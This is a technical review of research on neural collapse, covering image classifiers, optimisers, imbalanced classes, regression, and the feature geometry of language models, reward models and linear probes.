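Both kinds of test collapse must hold for training sets of every size, which makes the strong kind infeasible. Under strong test collapse, a network trained on only ten photographs would still map every new photograph to the point for its correct class, so one could use it to classify any image as well as possible. No learning method can do this. Letting the training set grow without limit would avoid this difficulty, but the definition would then no longer address learning from limited data, which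 it should help explain.

Weak test collapse is possible in principle. One could take any trained classifier and add layers that convert its prediction into a vector with a one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. Every new image would then map to one of C points, even if the predictions were random. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this, because the feature map is continuous after any finite number of steps. If one image can change gradually into another, the features must pass through the space between their two points.

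Hui and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiments on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks. They trained each network for 80,000 steps, until the loss was close to zero. They measured train collapse by dividing the scatter of features around their class means by the spread of those means on training images, and strong test collapse by computing the same ratio on test images. For weak test collapse, they used a clustering algorithm to find the C points that best fit the test features.

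The scatter of test features did not become negligible in any setting. In the ResNet18 examined most closely, it was smaller around the best-fitting points than around the class means, but it levelled off well above zero in both cases. Training scatter was much lower, though VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 kept a noticeable amount.

Part of that remaining training scatter may lie in the residual subspace, which Hui and colleagues' ratio includes but the 2020 study's pseudoinverse measure leaves out. They also don't list weight decay, which can help limit such scatter, among their training settings. The difference in measures doesn't explain the gap between training and test images, because they used the same kind of ratio for both.

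Hui and colleagues also varied the number of training images, from 12,500 to 50,000 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They ran a similar series for a VGG11 on FashionMNIST. With more training images, test features clustered more tightly and training features less tightly. The looser training clusters probably reflect limited training time, since Hui and colleagues expect training scatter to reach zero eventually for any number of images. They also warn against treating the tighter test clusters as a cause of better accuracy, because a network that makes fewer errors on new images must have less scatter across its decision boundaries, whatever the reason for the improvement.

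Tight clusters of training images therefore don't show how tightly new images will cluster. In this experiment, new images clustered less tightly as the training images clustered more tightly. Hui and colleagues concluded that collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon. They also found that features that had collapsed more transferred less well to new tasks.

### Optimisers and weight decay

The 2020 networks all used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but AdamW and similar optimisers are now standard for many models. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimiser affects collapse in more than 3,900 training runs of small ResNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. About 2,500 runs reached 99% training accuracy.

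Adam and AdamW both rescale the gradient separately for each weight, but they apply weight decay differently. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling, which Zhao and colleagues call coupled weight decay. AdamW rescales the gradient alone and then shrinks the weights in a separate step, which they call decoupled weight decay.

They tracked the sum of the class weight vectors. Centred class means add up to zero, so if the weights are proportional to them (NC3), the weights must add up to zero too. SGD with weight decay drives the sum towards zero automatically. For one training example with features h, the cross-entropy gradient for class c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Both p_c and y_c add up to one across classes, so the gradients add up to zero. The loss gradient therefore leaves the sum of the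 weight vectors unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it exponentially.

Rescaling breaks this balance. In the extreme case, an optimiser keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. With ten collapsed classes, each step then raises one class's weight in a given coordinate and lowers the other nine by the same amount, so the sum moves by eight times that amount when it should not move. With C classes and decay strength λ, decoupled decay stops the drift only when the sum reaches (C − 2)/λ in each coordinate. Coupled decay can eventually reverse the sign of the gradient, and the sum can return to zero if the learning rate falls suitably.

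The real optimisers behaved much like the extreme case. In the runs with the best NC3 values, Zhao and colleagues' measure of the sum was 0.000015 for SGD, 0.12 for Adam and 8.09 for AdamW. Training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 hardly changed this measure or NC3 for AdamW. Zhao and colleagues also note that Harun and two co-workers had earlier reported collapse under AdamW based on NC3 values of about 0.5, close to the 0.49 in Zhao and colleagues' AdamW run, where the weights were poorly aligned.

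Zhao and colleagues kept the total weight decay fixed and shifted it in steps from decoupled to coupled. Collapse became steadily stronger, especially in the angles and the alignment of the weights, while accuracy on held-out images hardly changed. This is better evidence about the claimed benefits of collapse than the comparison of early and late epochs, because much less else varies. At least for a small ResNet on MNIST, a network can generalise equally well with or without full collapse.

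### Vision transformers and other modern settings

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. In Súkeník and colleagues' depth experiments, deeper ones came closer to collapse, but the models were far from typical. They had only 64 features, a single attention head and one linear layer in each block's feed-forward part, and they trained for 5,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.005, ten times the usual value in 2020. Zhao and colleagues report that preliminary tests on vision transformers largely agreed with their findings about optimisers, but they leave larger models to future work.

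Other common training choices also weaken collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* describes a network trained with cross-entropy and Adam that had 100% training accuracy from the tenth epoch. After 600 epochs, its within-class scatter was still more than 0.076 times its between-class spread. Switching to squared loss after 200 epochs brought this ratio below 0.01 in networks with ReLU activations. With GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers, the lowest ratios were between 0.03 and 0.08. The experiments left out data augmentation because it increases variation within classes.

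A large modern vision model may combine AdamW, GELU, augmentation and relatively few passes over a huge dataset. Hui and colleagues point out that a model trained for less than one epoch does not collapse on its training set, because it never fits that data. The small-scale results therefore don't justify assuming that a large pretrained model has collapsed features. They suggest it is probably less collapsed than the networks of 2020.

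### Unequal classes and wrong labels

All the experiments so far used classes of equal size. Fang and colleagues predicted that when sizes are unequal, the weight vectors of the small classes can merge, which is called minority collapse. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST by making three, five or seven of the ten classes large and the rest small. The large classes kept all their 5,000 or 6,000 images, and the small ones kept a fraction. When more of the classes were large, the small classes' vectors merged at a lower ratio of large to small class size. In the extreme case, the lengths of the merged vectors also agreed to within about 0.01%.

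Adding data can then make a classifier worse. Fang and colleagues held the small classes at five or six images each and added images only to the large classes. By the time the large classes had 1,000 times as many images as the small ones, accuracy on new images from the small classes had fallen. NC2 fails here, but NC1 may still hold, because their theory predicts that each class's features still gather at its mean. The network also cannot reach zero training error once the small classes have merged. The harm is greatest when classes that are rare in training are common in use.

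A network that can memorise wrong labels should still collapse, with each mislabelled image at the mean of the class on its label. But an image that appears twice under different labels cannot be at both class means, because identical inputs always have identical features. The best compromise is halfway between the two means. If 1% of the images in each of ten classes also appear under another label, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance cannot fall below about 0.006. Neither Papyan and colleagues nor Súkeník and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels, so their results do not show how quickly collapse weakens as that share grows.

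### More classes than dimensions

Face-recognition systems, which treat each person as a class, can have far more classes than features, too many to form a simplex. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this by narrowing a ResNet18 to ten features and training it on CIFAR-100's 100 classes. They fixed all features and weight vectors at length one and divided the scores by a constant, the temperature, before computing probabilities. A low temperature makes the loss depend mostly on the wrong class with the highest score.

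At low temperatures, features still gathered at their class means and the weights still aligned with them, so NC1 and NC3 held. The weights approached a softmax code instead of a simplex. Jiang and colleagues define a softmax code as the arrangement of points on a sphere that maximises the smallest distance from any one point to the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region containing them). Test accuracy was also high only at low temperatures.

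For example, the best arrangement of four classes in a plane is a square. Unlike in a simplex, some pairs of classes are closer than others, so it matters which class is at which corner. Jiang and colleagues found that training tends to place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, near each other, and that forcing a different assignment made the model worse. Distances between class means therefore carry information about class similarity, which they would not in a perfect simplex.

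Their experiment depends on the fixed lengths. With ordinary weight decay and many classes, they found that features were neither equally long nor equally spaced. The theoretical paper *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) also finds that collapse persists when the classes outnumber the dimensions by more than one, but with shapes other than the simplex. An orthoplex consists of opposite pairs of points on perpendicular axes, which form a square in two dimensions.

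### Regression

Networks that predict numbers, such as a person's age or a car's speed and steering angle, have no classes, but they can show a related pattern called neural regression collapse. If a network predicts n numbers, its features may concentrate in an n-dimensional subspace, the smallest that can support n independent linear outputs.

In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to copy an expert's control of the joints of five simulated robots. Collapsed models, whose features lay almost entirely in the n-dimensional subspace, had higher error on new data than the other models.

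Their explanation uses intrinsic dimension, the number of degrees of freedom in a set of points, which may lie on a curved surface. They estimate it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each point and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ is at most μ is 1 − μ^(−d), so the median ratio is 2 for points along a line and 1.12 in six dimensions. For one robot, the six target numbers had an intrinsic dimension of 5.27, while the features of a collapsed model had 3.6. The output is a linear function of the features, so it cannot have more degrees of freedom than they do, and the model loses some of the variation in the targets. However, compressing the features improved predictions when they had more degrees of freedom than the targets and the data were scarce or noisy.

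Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, are more favourable. Their collapsed models had similar errors on training and new data, which they interpret as a sign that collapse helps generalisation. But a small gap between the two errors does not show that a less collapsed model would do worse. Andriopoulos and colleagues ran a more relevant test by comparing collapsed models with uncollapsed ones. However, they produced collapse mainly by increasing weight decay, which can also make a network fit badly when it is strong, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of collapse. In one of Rangamani and Unal's experiments, on artificial data, a large weight decay produced collapse and higher error on both training and test data.

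### Layers before the last

In a small experiment on 1,000 MNIST images, Hui and colleagues measured collapse in the earlier layers of a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the second collapsed later and less, and the first collapsed least. They called this cascading collapse and described the result as preliminary. It was unclear whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse fully or level off.

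In 2023 Rangamani and three co-workers reported that versions of the four properties hold in several layers of a classifier, and called this intermediate neural collapse. In a collapsed layer, features occupy only the C − 1 dimensions of the simplex.

Rangamani and Unal extended these layer-by-layer measurements to regression. They tested each layer for four conditions: little of the feature variance lies outside the n leading directions, those directions closely match the targets, the next layer's weights use the same directions, and a linear function of the features accurately predicts the targets. They tested a ResNet34 that estimates age from photographs of faces, a ResNet18 that predicts speed and steering from images of a simulated road, and several fully connected networks. In each network, they could identify a first collapsed layer, and all four conditions held from there to the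 output.

The driving network collapsed below its last layer with a weight decay of 0.005, but not with 0.0005 or less. Its training and test errors were low in both cases, so good performance does not show how many layers have collapsed.

The number of collapsed layers also depends on the task. Rangamani and Unal define a collapsed layer as one that contains only information about the target, but their four conditions are approximate and concern the directions with the most variance. A layer that meets them could still contain a small amount of other information in the remaining directions.

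The table lists what each group measured. "Training" and "new" refer to the images or other inputs behind the measurement.

| Setting | What appeared | Data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, seven balanced image datasets | NC1 to NC4, approximately | Training; new for NC4 | Papyan and colleagues |
| The same families, five datasets | NC1 in most cases | Training | Hui and colleagues |
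| The same networks | No NC1, only looser clustering | New | Hui and colleagues |
| Small ResNet, best AdamW run | NC1 and NC2, but not NC3 | Training | Zhao and colleagues |
| Small vision transformers | NC1 to NC3, closer with depth | Training | Súkeník and colleagues |
| VGG and ResNet, very unequal classes | No NC2; weights of small classes merge | Weights only | Fang and colleagues |
| ResNet18, 100 classes in ten dimensions | NC1 and NC3; softmax code in place of NC2 | Training | Jiang and colleagues |
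| Regression, last layer | Counterpart of NC1, with higher test error | Training | Andriopoulos and colleagues |
| Regression, several final layers | Counterparts of NC1 to NC4 | Training | Rangamani and Unal |
| Earlier layers of a small MNIST network | NC1, weaker in earlier layers | Training | Hui and colleagues |

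## Do language models collapse?

Next-token prediction is a classification task whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. At each position in a text, a language model turns the tokens so far into a feature vector h and gives every token c the score ⟨w_c, h⟩. Each position in the training text is one example, labeled with the token that follows. The class mean for "dog" is the average feature vector over all contexts that "dog" follows. The measures of neural collapse therefore apply to language models without modification.

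The conditions that favour collapse in image classifiers are mostly absent, however. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, identified four that fail.

The most obvious obstacle to neural collapse in language models is the number of classes. A simplex ETF for C classes needs at least C − 1 dimensions. In a language model each vocabulary token is a class, so GPT-2 has about 50,000 classes and Llama 3.1 about 128,000. Each model has far fewer dimensions in its hidden states.

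The classes also differ greatly in size. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each token is the correct next token about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Fang and colleagues showed that class imbalance can make the weight vectors of small classes merge.

Many contexts have several valid continuations. More than half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in three quarters of these cases. Like an image that appears under two labels, this context has a single feature vector, which cannot equal both class means. A model minimizes its loss at that position by giving the comma a probability of 75%, but the average loss is still at least 0.56.

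Language models also usually train for no more than a few epochs. They stop long before the terminal phase, in which image classifiers collapse.

Exact collapse is therefore impossible in ordinary pretraining, but language models could still move towards it as they get larger and train for longer.

### Small models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan tested for neural collapse in transformers trained on TinyStories. The transformers came in 30 shapes, with 64 to 1,024 features, 1 to 12 layers, and between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters. They trained them for 1, 3 or 10 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1. The stories contain 29,233 distinct tokens, and each token is a class, so even the widest models had 28 times as many classes as features.

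Across 230 models, within-class variability fell with size and training, and width reduced it more than depth did. Since the class means could not form a simplex, Wu and Papyan also measured how evenly the means were spread over a sphere. They scaled each centred mean to length one, computed the logarithm of the inverse distance between every pair, and checked how much this value varied across pairs. The means were more evenly spread in larger models. Models with lower within-class variability and more evenly spread means had a lower loss on held-out stories.

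The weights did not align with the class means, so NC3 failed. The average cosine between a token's weight vector and its class mean did not grow consistently with model size. The cosine only became less variable across tokens in larger models, a pattern Wu and Papyan call uniform duality. The models' predictions agreed with the nearest-mean rule (NC4) far more often than expected by chance, and more often in larger models.

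The results on angles are hard to interpret. The average cosine between class means fell to about 0.001, but centring alone pushes that average close to zero. Wu and Papyan took a rise in the variation of the cosines as a sign that some pairs of tokens stay close together. But they measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the average, and this ratio also rises when the average shrinks.

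Larger models have a lower loss for many reasons, so a correlation between collapse and loss across model sizes may be a side effect of size. To control for this, Wu and Papyan trained the same two-layer model with 768 features 21 times, for one epoch each, changing only the random seed for shuffling the training data. For each measure of collapse, they computed R², the share of the variation in held-out loss that it accounts for. They then randomly shuffled the pairing of measures and losses 10,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

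| Measure | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variability (NC1) | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths (NC2) | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles (NC2) | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread over the sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Weights aligned with means (NC3) | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniform duality | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest mean (NC4) | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Five of the seven p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but seven tests call for a stricter threshold of about 0.007, which variability collapse and equal angles do not meet. Uniform duality was related to loss across model sizes but not among the 21 copies, so it is probably a by-product of size. The high value for NC4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhao, Cheng and colleagues found that in image classifiers NC4 held whenever training accuracy was high. The even spread and the alignment of weights are therefore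 the best evidence that geometry and performance are linked at a fixed size. Wu and Papyan caution that a small model trained for one epoch with weak weight decay may not represent larger ones.

### How the variance divides in larger models

Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from three families: GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 3 billion). Abrahao ran the models on Wikipedia articles, recorded activations in the second-to-last layer, and used k-means clustering to sort the class means of the tokens into ten categories, which partly match parts of speech.

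The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

Σ_c n_c σ_c² + Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − m_k(c)‖² + Σ_k N_k ‖m_k − μ_G‖².

Here n_c is the number of contexts that token c follows, and σ_c² is the mean squared distance of their features from their mean μ_c. Category k has mean m_k and N_k contexts, k(c) is the category of token c, and μ_G is the mean feature over all contexts. The first sum is the variance within each token's contexts, the second is the variance between tokens of the same category, and the third is the variance between categories. Under full variability collapse, the first sum would be zero.

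| Model | Within a token's contexts | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the 14 models, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts of the same token and 4–12% was between categories. The exception was GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost on a line. These figures cover about 500 frequent tokens per model, but the split hardly changed when Abrahao extended the analysis to about 25,000 tokens in eight of the models.

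By the standard of image classifiers, this is very far from collapse. The class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) between categories ranged from 3.3 to 9.9 in the models other than GPT-2 XL. In the three-class example at the start, it was 0.007 for tight clusters and 1.34 for widely scattered ones.

Even the small share of variance between categories may be partly an artefact of k-means, which finds clusters in any elongated cloud of points. Abrahao ran k-means on random points with the same covariance as the real class means. Measured against random groupings, the clusters in the real data were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as distinct as those in the random points. But the categories are not merely an artefact, because untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure, and grouping tokens by part of speech, without any clustering, divided the variance similarly.

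### Does variability fall with size?

Wu and Papyan reported that variability falls sharply as models get larger, while Abrahao found no consistent trend in any of the three model families. They disagree at least partly because they measured variability differently.

Wu and Papyan divided the standard CDNV a second time by the squared distance between the two class means, to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to tell apart. Doubling the length of every feature vector in a model would leave the standard CDNV unchanged but reduce their version to a quarter of its value. This matters because their wider models had longer class means. If the typical size of each coordinate stays the same while the width grows from 64 to 1,024, squared distances grow 16-fold and their measure falls 16-fold, even though the classes are no tighter relative to the distances between them.

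The same measure had produced Abrahao's false 145-fold improvement. A check with parts of speech seemed to confirm the improvement only because it also used that measure. With the standard CDNV, the trend across Pythia models was flat or slightly reversed.

Wu and Papyan's measure of equal lengths has a similar weakness, because it makes longer vectors look more equal. They took the logarithm of each class mean's length and divided the standard deviation of these logarithms by their average. Two means with lengths of 10 and 20 give 0.13, while lengths of 100 and 200 give 0.07, even though one mean is twice as long as the other in both cases.

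Their other trends do not have this problem, because the spread over the sphere, the alignment of weights and the agreement with the nearest mean do not depend on vector length. Differences in width also cannot explain the correlations among the 21 copies, which all had the same width.

Variability may still have fallen in the TinyStories models. Some trained for ten epochs on simple stories whose next word is often easy to guess, which should favour collapse. Recomputing the standard CDNV for the 230 models would show whether variability fell. For models pretrained on ordinary text, Abrahao's shares are better evidence because they have no units, and they show no sign that larger models collapse further, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

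### The information floor

Abrahao argues that the remaining variance is necessary for storing information about the context, and is not unfinished collapse that more training or larger models would eventually remove. Abrahao also derives a lower bound on this variance, called the information floor.

Take a category with only two tokens, "tea" and "coffee", and let u be the difference between their weight vectors. Given that one of the two comes next, the model's probability for "tea" is

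q = 1/(1 + e^(−⟨u, h⟩)).

If all contexts for this category had the same features, q would be the same in all of them. The model could learn that "tea" is more common overall, but not that it is more likely in a story set in London than in one set in Rome.

Suppose half of the contexts are set in London, where the correct probability of "tea" is 0.9, and half in Rome, where it is 0.1. The model predicts these values only if ⟨u, h⟩ is 2.2 for the London contexts and −2.2 for the Rome ones. The features must therefore differ along u, and their variance is at least 4.8/‖u‖².

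Abrahao's general result for two tokens is

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

D is the mean squared distance of the category's features from their mean, q̄ is the average of q, and R is an upper limit on the length of u. I is the mutual information between the context and the choice of token, which is the average amount the context reduces the model's uncertainty about the choice. In the example, q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37, so the floor is about 1.5/R², a third of the variance the example needs. If the context did not affect the choice, I and the floor would both be zero.

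The floor follows from combining three inequalities. The information I is at most the variance of q divided by q̄(1 − q̄). Since q changes at most a quarter as fast as ⟨u, h⟩, its variance is at most a sixteenth of the variance of ⟨u, h⟩. The variance of ⟨u, h⟩ is at most R²D.

For categories with more than two tokens, the floor is only a conjecture. Abrahao expects its constant to shrink quickly as categories grow, and to be 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller for a category of about 500 tokens. At that size, the floor would mean that some spread must exist, but it would not give a useful estimate of how much.

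The floor also rules out less than the title *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* suggests. It applies to the spread within a category, not within one token's contexts. If the city almost completely determined whether "tea" or "coffee" came next, the features of all contexts before "tea" could be at one point and those of all contexts before "coffee" at another. Each token's features would have collapsed, but the category would still satisfy the floor.

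The features of a token's contexts spread out because the next token is uncertain. In the example, a tenth of the contexts before "tea" are set in Rome, so their features are at the Rome point. As a result, 36% of the category's variance is within tokens and 64% is between them. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, 96% would be within tokens. Text is often hard to predict, so even a model without any unnecessary scatter could have most of its variance within tokens, which is the pattern Abrahao found.

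### Testing the information account

If features spread out because token choices depend on context, they should spread out more in categories where the choices depend more on context, meaning those with higher I. Abrahao tested this in four models with four ways of grouping the tokens. In all 16 combinations, categories with higher I tended to have a larger spread between their tokens' means. In the combinations with more than ten categories, the rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.85. The total variance within a category showed no consistent relation to I.

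The spread and *I* both came from the same model, so part of the match could be automatic. Two checks make this unlikely. Estimating *I* from word counts, without the model's own probabilities, still gave a correlation of 0.68 after controlling for other properties of the categories. When Abrahao used part-of-speech categories, which are comparable across models, *I* from one model predicted the spread in another for all 12 pairings, with a median rank correlation of 0.76.

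Abrahao also found that the two-token inequality held for all 286 pairs of tokens tested, but this only confirms the arithmetic, since the inequality is proved. The more informative result is that the measured variance along u was typically 21 times the minimum set by the inequality, so that minimum accounts for little of the variance.

The information account has good support for the differences between tokens of a category, which make up 4–13% of the variance. It is an interpretation for the 79–91% of the variance that lies within tokens. The tea-and-coffee calculation makes that interpretation plausible, but the floor does not prove it.

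### Why the categories do not form a simplex

Weight decay is a separate reason to expect categories to be arranged unevenly. Each token has its own weight vector, so weight decay penalizes a component shared by a whole category once for every token in it. If two categories have 10 and 40 tokens, the total penalty for a given difference between their average weight vectors is smallest when the smaller category's average is four times as long as the larger category's, whereas a simplex requires equal lengths.

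Abrahao found that in trained models, categories with more tokens had shorter average weight vectors in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary coverage and number of categories. The effect was much weaker than the two-category formula predicts, and weight decay may not be its only cause, because averaging many vectors that point in different directions tends to produce a short vector anyway. Abrahao acknowledges that isolating the role of weight decay would take training runs that vary it.

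### A rise, a fall and a partial return

Abrahao tracked the share of variance that lies between categories through pretraining, using the many intermediate versions of each Pythia model that the developers published. Each training step processes about two million tokens. The share stayed near 3% for the first 16 steps, jumped between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% by step 512. It then fell to about 6% somewhere between steps 4,000 and 32,000.

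In four of the six model sizes, the share later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, it rose from 6.5% at step 4,000 to 11.4% at step 143,000. The largest model recovered only slightly, and in Pythia-1B the share ended at 4.6%, which Abrahao cannot explain. The models' predictions improved throughout.

Abrahao set four criteria before repeating the analysis on OLMo-2-1B, a model from a different developer. The share was 0.2% before training, 20.1% after one billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after four trillion. The results met three of the criteria. The fourth required the CDNV to end at least 30% above its early minimum, but it ended 21% above.

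The late rise could have been an artefact. Abrahao defined the categories by clustering the final version of each model, so later versions might seem more structured only because they resemble the final one. Grouping by part of speech avoids this problem, and in OLMo-2-1B it gave the same pattern, with a peak of 12.8%, a low of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%.

Image classifiers continue to collapse late in training. These language models came closest to collapsing into categories within about their first thousand steps, then became less collapsed.

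### Structure that fades in artificial languages

An early peak also occurs in networks that do go on to collapse. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) begins with the puzzle of why language models clearly represent similarities in meaning, when the theory predicts features that depend only on the label. This prediction applies when each example has a single label. Nearly all long contexts meet that condition, because they almost never occur twice in the training data and so have only one recorded continuation.

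One study trained transformers on three artificial languages in which each input has exactly one correct answer. In the simplest language, an input consists of an identity number, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word such as "small circle". The answer is one of eight combinations of colour and shape. If the features of these eight classes form a simplex, "red circle" is exactly as far from "red square" as from "blue star". If the features reflect meaning, "red circle" should be closer to "red square".

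After 30 epochs on the 800 inputs, the similarities between features closely matched the number of attributes the inputs shared, with a correlation close to one in some models. By 10,000 epochs this pattern had weakened, and the features had moved towards a simplex. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a lack of dimensions did not cause the early structure.

The other two languages had grammars, one with simple subject-verb-object sentences and one with nested phrases. In both, structure based on meaning peaked early in training, but traces remained after 10,000 epochs. In the nested language, models with only eight or sixteen features kept the most of this structure. It could also remain visible in earlier and intermediate layers after fading near the output.

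In these languages the structure faded and did not recover, whereas in Abrahao's real models it partly returned. The difference in training probably explains much of this. A network that sees the same few hundred or few thousand examples 10,000 times can memorise every answer, after which similarities in meaning no longer help to reduce the training loss. A language model that sees mostly new text has to keep using those similarities. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave open what happens when a model sees each example only once, which is closer to how developers pretrain language models.

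### Fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuning a language model to sort texts into two or three classes removes most of the obstacles to collapse, because there are far fewer classes than features, each text has one label, and training can continue for many epochs. Kothapalli suggested in 2022 that researchers measure collapse in such models.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied neural collapse in BERT-Base, an older language model. They fine-tuned it to recognise toxic comments (two classes) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (three classes). They wanted to know why retraining only the last layer on held-out data can improve accuracy on underrepresented groups. They first guessed that collapse had biased the original last layer towards the majority.

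They found no strong evidence of collapse. The pseudoinverse measure of NC1 fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out texts differed by less than a factor of ten. The benefit of retraining came mainly from a better balance of groups in the held-out data.

This is weaker evidence against collapse than it seems. BERT-Base produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token, and a classifier built on it normally uses only one of these vectors. But for the toxic comments, Hill and colleagues measured features with 168,960 entries, which is 220 times 768, so they apparently joined the vectors of all 220 token positions. Training puts little direct pressure on the vectors that the classifier does not use, so these could stay scattered even if the one it uses collapsed. Measuring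 that single vector would be a much better test.

*Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) also treats tokens as classes and examines language models trained to reduce social bias. Of the four neural collapse properties, only the alignment between weights and class means (NC3) improved as expected in these models. The measures of the other three were unstable.

### Reward models and preference training

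Reward models score a language model's answers during training. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer that turns a language model's final hidden state into a single score. They then train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the first is better is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

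This layer has one weight vector and no fixed classes, so the four properties do not carry over directly. In the unconstrained features model, if every answer appears in only one pair, the optimum is the same as in the two-class case, with all preferred answers sharing one feature vector and all rejected answers sharing its opposite. But if people prefer answer A to B and B to C, the three answers lie along a line, with B between A and C. The natural counterpart of neural collapse here is therefore neural regression collapse with a single output, where the features vary along only one direction.

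Real reward models probably do not collapse fully. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) proposes a training method that uses a reward model's hidden states as well as its score, because the hidden states also capture how answers relate to each other in meaning and preference. In a fully collapsed reward model, the hidden states would add nothing to the score. This evidence is indirect and does not measure how much of the variance lies outside the scoring direction.

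Developers also use preference pairs to train chat models directly. Neither Wu and Papyan nor Abrahao measured models after this kind of training, but *ECHO* (2026) describes how it changes the geometry of the models' hidden states. Across 17 lineages of base models, training shifted the final hidden states of preferred and rejected answers in the same direction at every position. The loss compares the two answers, so it barely penalises a shift they share. Once the shift raises one token's score above the scores of the tokens the base model would have predicted, the model's output can break down, even though the model still ranks held-out pairs well.

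In "vocabulary collapse", the features move together instead of gathering at separate class means, so despite the name it is not neural collapse. The usual measures of neural collapse would not detect it, because they first subtract the overall mean, which removes any shift common to all the features.

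## What can a linear probe still read from a collapsed layer?

Suppose we train a network to sort ten equally common kinds of image into two groups of five, then fit a probe to recover the ten kinds. If collapse is exact on both training and new images, every image has one of only two feature vectors. A probe must give the same answer for all images that share a vector, so it can be right about at most one kind per vector. Each kind makes up 10% of the images, so no probe, linear or otherwise, can exceed 20% accuracy. Hui and colleagues used this argument to show that complete collapse on new data would be undesirable. With C equally common kinds and k distinct feature vectors, the maximum accuracy is k/C.

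This ceiling did not apply to the networks that Hui and colleagues trained, because their features for new images stayed scattered. In such a network, a probe's success can depend on whether it is fitted to training images or new ones. If the features of the training images had collapsed exactly, a probe fitted to them would receive the same vector for all five kinds in a group and could not learn to tell them apart. A probe fitted to new images might still succeed.

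### Two subtypes hidden in one class

The three-class example from the start shows how little scatter a probe needs. Suppose class 1 contains two equally common subtypes, whose features centre on (1, 0, 0.01) and (1, 0, −0.01), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.005 along every axis. The third axis is the residual subspace, so the subtypes don't affect the network's own scores. A probe that checks the sign of the third coordinate is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

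This layer has collapsed by all three measures of variability. If the other two classes have the same structure, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C is 0.00003, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) is 0.0002 and the CDNV is 0.00006. Each is less than a hundredth of its value for the tight clusters in the first table. The pseudoinverse measure excludes the third axis, but the other two include it and are still close to zero.

If training shrank every deviation from a class mean by another factor of a thousand, all three measures would fall by a factor of a million, and the probe could still reach 97.7%. Measures of collapse compare scatter with the distance between the trained classes, but the probe's accuracy depends on the distance between the subtypes relative to the noise around them, so only exact collapse forces the accuracy to chance.

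### The direction a probe finds

In general, the best direction depends on both the group means and the noise. Let a property divide the examples into groups 0 and 1 with means μ₀ and μ₁, and let Σ_W now be the covariance within these two groups, which need not be classes the network learned. A probe with weights w turns each feature vector h into the number ⟨w, h⟩. The group averages of this number differ by wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀), and its variance within a group is wᵀΣ_W w. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1936 to choose the w that maximises

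(wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀))² / (wᵀΣ_W w).

If we substitute u = Σ_W^(1/2) w, the ratio becomes (uᵀΣ_W^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₀))²/‖u‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is largest when u points along Σ_W^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₀). Converting back to w gives

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

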